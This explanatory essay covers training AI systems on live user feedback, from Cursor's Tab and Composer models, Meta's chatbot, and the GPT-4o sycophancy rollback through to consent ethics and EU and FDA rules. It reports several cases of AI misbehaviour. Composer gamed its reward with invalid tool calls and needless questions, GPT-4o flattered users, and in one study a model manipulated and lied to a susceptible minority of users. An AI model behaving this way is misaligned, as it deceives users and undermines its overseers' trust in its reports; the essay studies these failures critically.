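Cursor is the best-documented code editor. SpaceX bought it in August 2026 and has since renamed it Grok Build (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026). Even Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, mainly in simulation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on a large set of coding tasks in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. Cursor adds live learning because simulation can reproduce a computer very realistically, but not a user.

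### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The system was handling over 400 million requests a day when Cursor described it in September 2025.

Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward from showing a suggestion is

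$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. This is the lender's utility formula with $c = 0.25$. It also has selective labels, because a suggestion that the model withholds is never accepted or rejected. (The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further ones.)

The training method lets the model choose partly at random and then makes the choices that earned more reward more likely. Each update requires data from the current version, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before updating it again. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, or 25 to 33 million requests if they arrive evenly through the day.

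The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, whatever the old acceptance rate was (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and programmers gained mainly from fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would show 79 in the same situations and users would accept 38.4% of them, or about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49, which would double the simplified reward.

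*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that gets more information from each request by tracking the code a programmer eventually leaves where the model was asked for a suggestion. A second language model trims this code to a suitable length, and the first then learns to produce it directly. The programmer's own typing supplies an answer even after a rejected suggestion, which removes much of the selective-labels problem. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. But the method treats whatever remains in the file as correct, so a programmer who accepts a faulty suggestion without noticing the fault will teach the model to repeat it.

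### Composer

Composer carries out larger tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described its live training in March 2026. Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Collect billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Convert users' responses into rewards and adjust the model.
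3. Run the new version through a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
4. Release it if the results are good.

Cursor measured the benefit for one version, Composer 1.5, in an A/B test. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The company doesn't give the starting levels or the margins of error. If these are relative changes, a starting level of 80% of edits staying in the code would rise to about 82%.

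Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, trying a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, so an invalid call, which earns nothing, is the better choice. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as failures.

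In the other case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and the model avoided the penalty for bad edits by asking clarifying questions instead. Questions are often useful, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking them. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until staff noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation but harder to get away with, because real users want their work done. They say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. But in both of these cases the reward didn't capture that. Staff discovered the loss of edits by monitoring something other than the reward, and users had to deal with the needless questions until then.

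### What Cursor's figures leave out

The published results compare one version with another, so they indicate how much better off users will be with the newer one. They don't include the average result across all the versions people used during training, or the losses to users who got a version worse than the one before.

Suppose a bad version lowers the share of edits that users keep by five percentage points for one five-hour cycle, and the next version is one point better than the original. Users would need 25 hours with the better version to make up for the loss. An A/B test between the original and the better version would show the one-point gain but not the earlier loss.

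The tests before each release should catch versions that are obviously broken. However, Cursor trains on live use because it can't simulate users well, so its offline tests are weakest at predicting how users will react. Some versions that pass will probably be worse in practice.

These losses are likely to be small for most programmers, because they can reject a bad suggestion in a second and each version lasts only a few hours. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, so a bug found a month later doesn't affect the reward for the version that wrote it. Later versions also have to work with the faulty code, and comparing versions on the same files would miss this source of policy regret.

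Cursor could fill most of this gap by publishing the average reward for each released version, weighted by use, along with results for a small share of users kept on an old version.

### Training a chatbot on heart reactions

A programmer usually keeps an edit because it works. But in conversation, a reward based on users' reactions may favour a pleasant reply over a helpful one.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used feedback from users of Meta's chatbot to train it. Users can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply. The researchers trained a model on a million past examples to predict which replies would get one, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

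| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The word "bye" became more common because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and took on a more cheerful tone. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

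Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The training also changed the other 99.9% of replies, and hearts provide almost no information about whether those got better or worse.

Han and colleagues summarise the result as up to 28% more Love reactions while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the version with 28% more Love reactions had a 16% lower helpfulness score. They prefer the version with the smaller weight. The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on paid annotators' preferences, so it is only a rough guide to how users fared. Still, a company that defined utility as Love reactions would have recorded its highest effective utility with the version that had the lowest helpfulness score.

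### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with or flatter the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

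The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

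Before release, OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a *New York Times* report that the winning version did well because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against releasing it.

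The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the measures it uses in such tests, and it had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up clicks. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, then flattery raises both the reward in training and the score in the test. Trying a new version on a few users first limits the harm only if the company measures something that would reveal it.

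The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how many of them the update harmed, or how badly. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

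It isn't clear how much user feedback in general is to blame for sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how training on human preferences can strengthen a bias towards agreement already present in those preferences, though it assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined open models at successive stages of training and found that sycophancy was largely in place before preference training, which often added little. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), people prefer somewhat more validating answers on average, but often when agreement is appropriate. Neither of the last two studies covers ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but they suggest that this data more likely strengthened an existing tendency than created one.

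### Manipulating a susceptible minority

Training a language model on user feedback can make it flatter every user, which is fairly easy to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that such training can also make the model behave harmfully towards only a few users.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training that behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and supplied thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. After each round of conversations, Williams and colleagues trained the model on this feedback and repeated the process with the updated version. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

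- Some users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that gave it. The model learned to encourage them.
- In a booking task the system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

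In a further experiment on the first scenario, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and kept giving the rest appropriate advice. It also learned to target users this way when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

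Suppose, for example, that 20 of a product's 1,000 users are susceptible to manipulation. An honest version gets a thumbs-up from 784 of the other 980 users and from 4 of the susceptible ones, an approval rate of 78.8%. A manipulative version treats the 980 identically but gets a thumbs-up from 18 of the 20, which raises approval to 80.2%. If good advice improves a person's welfare by 1, and the harmful encouragement that the manipulative version gives the 20 susceptible users lowers theirs by 10, average welfare falls from 1 to 0.78. Average measured effective utility is nevertheless higher for the manipulative version, and an analyst who calculated regret from the ratings would conclude that the honest version was the worse policy. A follow-up survey of 100 random users would include only about two of the people harmed.

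Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem either. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original. Williams and colleagues then mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the benchmark scores. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model replaced lies about the booking with subtler attempts to talk the user out of it.

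The main limitation is that the experiments involved no real people. Williams and colleagues chose scenarios where they expected trouble. In one, which they describe as unrealistic, users who follow harmful advice go on to have a good experience. The experiments show that a model can find and exploit users who reward harmful answers. How far the result applies to real products depends on whether such users exist and how common they are.

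### Evidence from real people

Later studies suggest that some real users reward answers that are bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Compared with people who got a non-sycophantic version, those who got a sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. An A/B test scored on answer ratings, trust or willingness to use the chatbot again would have selected the sycophantic version. The study measured what people intended to do about the conflict, not what they did or how the relationship turned out.

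Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern in everyday tasks. A chatbot designed to be objective was more accurate than the sycophantic ones when users pressured it, but users rated it less satisfying and less respectful.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report more reassuring results. Their 1,500 participants made economic and social decisions, some after talking to a chatbot and some without one. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from that leaning and made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, it moderated people's leanings less, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

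These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared two chatbots but had no group without a chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot can be better than no chatbot and still worse than a franker one, in which case its users gain but the company still has regret. But the studies reached different conclusions about what users like, possibly because Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version was much more sycophantic than products on the market, or because people want validation more in a personal quarrel than in an investment decision.

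The evidence closest to live training comes from ratings that people gave in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, potentially distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

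In a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where the harm seemed to have happened, the ratings depended on its type. Conversations in which users had acted against their values, for example by sending a message the chatbot wrote and then regretting it, got a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. Those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs got a higher share than average, which makes sense because people who believe something false don't know they have a reason to complain.

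The data don't show how the same users would have rated a better answer, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also took a model that predicts human preferences, like those companies use in training, and tested it on prompts designed to invite harmful answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest didn't reduce the rate of harmful answers, but it didn't raise it much either, so training on preferences doesn't always make this problem worse.

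## Consent and regulation when a system learns on people

Doctors are supposed to give each patient the best treatment available, so assigning a treatment partly to learn from the result needs a justification. The usual one is equipoise, which means that nobody knows which treatment is better, so no patient gets one that the doctor has reason to think inferior. An adaptive system weakens this justification as it collects evidence about which treatment is better.

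### How learning erodes equipoise

On the strictest reading, equipoise requires the doctor to consider two treatments exactly equally promising. The first patient's result would end that equality, as in the Thompson sampling example, where a single failure on treatment A raised the chance that B was better to two in three. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed clinical equipoise instead, which requires only that experts disagree about which treatment is better. The patient's own doctor can still prefer one, and the trial should end when its results would settle the disagreement.

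Suppose treatment A has succeeded for 50% of its patients and treatment B for 60%. For someone with no prior opinion, the chance that A is the better treatment is about 16% after 50 patients on each, 2% after 200 and 0.07% after 500. Reasonable experts could still disagree at 16%, but hardly at 0.07%. No formula gives the point at which equipoise ends, but planners can ask experts before the trial what evidence would change their practice, and stop the trial once they have that evidence.

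Thompson sampling assigns A less often as equipoise fades, but when A has a 2% chance of being better, one patient in fifty still gets a treatment that is 98% likely to be worse. Some designs also set a permanent minimum, such as the 5% per option in the Jordanian experiment. A system that ran indefinitely with that minimum would keep giving A to one person in twenty, however strong the evidence against A became. Equipoise can't justify those assignments. The operator may have another reason for them, such as the possibility that success rates will change, but then some people take an expected loss for the benefit of others, and it seems right to ask them first.

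Equipoise raises two further problems outside medicine. Experts can only weigh results they have seen, so a company that keeps its interim results private can't appeal to the experts' uncertainty. Experts may also be uncertain which treatment is better on average when the system's data make clear which is better for a particular person. If treatment B is clearly better than treatment A for people over 70 and clearly worse for everyone else, the two may look equal overall, but equipoise doesn't justify a contextual bandit assigning A to a 75-year-old.

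### Experiments without a fixed plan

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) discuss systems that experiment on their users autonomously. They apply three principles from research ethics: protecting users' autonomy, minimising the risk to them, and distributing that risk fairly. They also point out that some common safeguards are hard to apply to such systems.

A planned experiment has a protocol that states the question, the options, who can take part and when the experiment ends. An ethics committee can read the protocol in advance, and researchers can tell participants their chance of getting each option. When an algorithm chooses whom to test and never stops, there may be no such document. The chances change with every update, and the operator may add new options later. A user could still agree to general limits, such as a maximum risk per decision, but not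 to known odds of getting each option.

The algorithm also affects who bears the risk. Suppose it learns separately about a large group, with 500 results on each treatment, and a small one, with 50. If A and B have the same success rates as before in both groups, Thompson sampling gives the next member of the small group a 16% chance of receiving A, compared with less than 0.1% for the next member of the large group. The small group is experimented on more because there is less data about it, even though nobody chose this. This adds to the unequal burdens that arise when groups share data.

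Letting users opt out is a common safeguard, but it shifts the burden of exploration to the users who remain. If a system needs 500 exploratory decisions among 10,000 users, each user has a 5% chance of getting one. If half opt out, the chance rises to 10% for the rest, many of whom may not have noticed the setting. The results may also no longer apply to those who opted out.

### Testing without consent

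Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people without the institutional checks that medicine adopted after its scandals. Her examples include tests of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, where people can hardly refuse. According to Imperial College London, LinkedIn ran thousands of experiments on 20 million workers over five years without their knowledge, and these affected their ability to get a job. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub reports that nearly 40% of users care more about transparency in such experiments than about any other factor.

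Defenders reply that companies and governments change their policies all the time without asking anyone. In *Experiments and Consent*, the blogger jefftk (2019) points out that most fields neither require nor expect informed consent to experiments. On this view, applying an untested policy to everyone is also an experiment, but nobody learns from it because it has no comparison group.

Suppose a service handles 10,000 people a month, and a new policy is equally likely to raise or lower their success rate by five percentage points. If the service adopts the policy for everyone and never learns its effect, it gains or loses 6,000 successes over a year, and the expected change is zero. If it instead tries the policy on half the people for one month and then uses the better policy for everyone, it gains 5,750 successes in the good case and loses 250 in the bad case. Testing first therefore gains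 2,750 successes on average and cuts the worst loss from 6,000 to 250.

The argument is strong when both policies would be acceptable for everyone and nobody knows which is better. An adaptive system meets the second condition only at the start. Later, exploration means giving people an option that looks worse on the evidence the operator already has, so it is not fair to compare it to imposing an untested policy on everyone. The argument also does not justify secrecy. People can see and protest a policy that applies to everyone, but a user in an undisclosed test may never learn that others got something different.

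### Whether people object to experiments as such

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested public attitudes in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director prints it on doctors' badges, others that the director displays it on posters, and others that the director randomly assigns patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

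When participants explained their ratings in four of the studies, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although the policy also affected people without their consent. Healthcare workers reacted much like the public. The effect was similar but about 30% smaller when people read about a walk-in clinic where patients already got one drug or the other depending on which doctor was free.

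Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to an experiment that gives each person one or the other, even if none of them dislikes experiments. The table applies this idea to seven of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios. The last column adds together the people who objected to each policy, assuming nobody objected to both.

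| Scenario | Object to A | Object to B | Object to experiment | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| Health worker recruitment | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
| Poverty alleviation | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 34.7% |
| Teacher well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 39.9% |
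| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 39.5% |

In every row, objections to the policies could account for all or nearly all of the objections to the experiment. The hospital and drug scenarios don't fit this explanation, but Dietvorst and colleagues criticized those on other grounds. For example, only the people who read about the experiment learned that the doctor was unsure how to treat patients.

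Settling the matter required asking the same people about both policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) did this with 1,955 participants in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*. In four of five scenarios, the experiment's average rating was lower than that of each person's less preferred policy. Across all five, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, so the additive explanation can't account for every objection. However, while 44% ranked the experiment worst, 37% ranked it best.

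Later studies disagree about how general the reaction is. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, describes seven replications with 5,200 people that varied the wording, country and recruitment method, and concludes that the reaction doesn't generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the one direct replication did reproduce it, and that the other six changed the scenarios in several ways. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28–57% rated the experiment below both policies it compared. The reaction was weakest for new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because nobody could assume experts already knew what worked.

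Disapproval also doesn't always decide what people do. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about a programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% picked an experiment as the most morally appropriate option. In a separate group whose choices could determine what happened to 200 households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 welfare officials and practitioners. Participants could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a personal reason to want the information, though policymakers normally have some reason to want it too.

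The studies suggest that a substantial minority dislikes experiments in themselves, and that the way an experiment is described strongly affects how people react to it. All of the scenarios above compare two fixed policies, so they are only indirect evidence about algorithms that keep changing who gets what. Public dislike of a practice does not show that it is wrong, but it does give operators a reason to hide their experiments, which would make the problem of consent worse.

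### Randomised loans and randomised bail

Lending and bail are harder cases because a decision can harm people other than the one it concerns. They also have selective labels, so the system learns only when it approves a loan or releases a defendant.

A lender that needs 70% of its loans repaid, and believes that half of a certain group would repay, might grant exploratory loans to 5% of 1,000 applicants from that group. It would expect 25 of the 50 borrowers to default. All 50 applied and could have declined the loan, but they didn't know that the lender expected half of them to default. Their consent would be much better informed if the lender told them this and said that it was lending partly to learn. The lender could also reduce the harm by making these loans small or by not reporting defaults to credit agencies. But people may repay less when a default has fewer consequences, and the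 results would then be a less reliable guide to ordinary loans. Third parties such as guarantors, relatives and other customers may also lose money, but the lender can limit those losses and compensate for some of them.

In bail decisions, the defendant usually gains from an exploratory release and would gladly consent. The risk falls on possible victims, whom nobody can identify in advance. Suppose a court detains 1,000 defendants a year because a risk tool predicts that 40% of them would be rearrested if released. If the tool is right, releasing 50 of them at random would lead to 20 expected rearrests. If the true rate is 20%, the court would see about 10, which would be fairly good evidence that about 800 of the 1,000 people it detains each year would not have been rearrested.

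Someone who considers only total harms and benefits may find this an easy choice, because the present policy also does serious harm, which goes unrecorded. The objection is that the court would expose particular people to a danger it had predicted in order to gain information. The defenders' argument about untested policies doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes that both policies are acceptable for everyone, and many people would not accept releasing all 1,000.

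Consent can't settle whether to explore when the people at risk are unknown. A legislature or another public body would have to authorise the exploration and limit the offences and the predicted risk it covers. A court should first look for sources of information that put fewer people at risk. Judges differ in leniency, so past releases already reveal some of the missing outcomes, as past loans do when loan officers apply different standards. Researchers can also randomise the advice instead of the decision. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they varied whether the judge saw a risk score and left the release decision to the judge.

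Random refusals are much harder to defend than random acceptances. A court that detained low-risk defendants at random would take away their liberty and learn nothing about how they would have behaved if released. The logistic policy in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* makes random refusals, which is an ethical as well as a statistical reason to prefer the semi-logistic version.

### The EU AI Act

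The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring and several uses in policing and the courts as high-risk. It generally exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this provision remains in the amended Act. But the exemption doesn't cover tests on people in real conditions. Providers may run those tests under a plan, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 60*. A test can last six months, with one extension of six more, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

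*Article 61* of the EU AI Act requires participants to give informed consent before a test (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The provider must explain the test's aims, its expected duration and any possible inconvenience. Participants can refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving reasons and without being disadvantaged (The Art of Service, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.61*). Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement when asking for consent would make the test impossible, but they must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

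These rules protect people in a temporary trial, but they are poorly suited to a system that keeps learning permanently. Once the system is on the market, the testing rules no longer apply, so the Act doesn't require consent for exploration in ordinary use. The consent rules also cover only participants, which excludes the possible victim of a released defendant. Providers must tell participants about possible inconvenience, but not about the probability of getting an option that already looks worse.

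For systems on the market, *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. If a system continues to learn, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs (the Act calls these "feedback loops"). A lender that retrains only on the applicants it accepted seems a clear example. Exploratory loans are one way to break that loop, so the rule could give lenders a reason to explore without requiring them to tell the applicants.

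Under Article 43, a provider can describe in its original documentation how a learning system and its performance will change. Changes within that description don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements.

The consent rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Amendments that widen access to real-world testing became applicable the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The main high-risk duties, including those on accuracy and feedback loops, will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed parts of the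 Act until the necessary standards and support were in place. A European lender therefore needs consent to test an unreleased credit model on applicants, but until December 2027 it has no duty under the Act to control the feedback loops of a model already in use.

None of these provisions requires a provider to measure what people lose while a system learns, though the provisions on monitoring after release come closest. The European Commission's *Recital 155* says that providers should monitor their systems in use, partly to catch risks from those that continue to learn, and Article 72 requires them to collect data on performance throughout a system's lifetime. A provider could calculate effective utility from such data if it also recorded people's outcomes, but the Act doesn't require this calculation or a comparison with the previous version or the best available policy. The Act also requires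 reports of serious incidents, but these would miss a small loss spread over many people.

### Change plans for US medical devices

US law has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device normally needs new permission from the FDA. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

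For devices that use AI, FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, with the performance it must reach
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically and those that staff make by hand. Such a plan lets a manufacturer release versions that have passed a test, but it does not give general permission to try unproven ones on patients. A manufacturer that assigns patients to different versions to find out whether they are safe and effective is generally running a clinical investigation. This normally requires ethical review and informed consent, although the FDA allows ethics committees to waive consent for some minimal-risk studies.

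The plans don't require manufacturers to add up losses during learning either. Suppose version 1 of a diagnostic device finds 90% of cases of a disease. Version 2 scores 92% in testing, but finds only 86% in practice because hospitals use different scanners. After three months the manufacturer replaces it with version 3, which scores 94% in testing and in use. The test results improve steadily, but if 1,000 people with the disease used the device during those three months, version 2 missed 140 cases, where version 1 would have missed 100.

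The law lets the FDA require that a plan include notification if the device doesn't work as intended, and manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Either rule might reveal the fault, but neither requires anyone to calculate the 40 additional missed diagnoses. The manufacturer could estimate that number by following up a sample of patients on each version.
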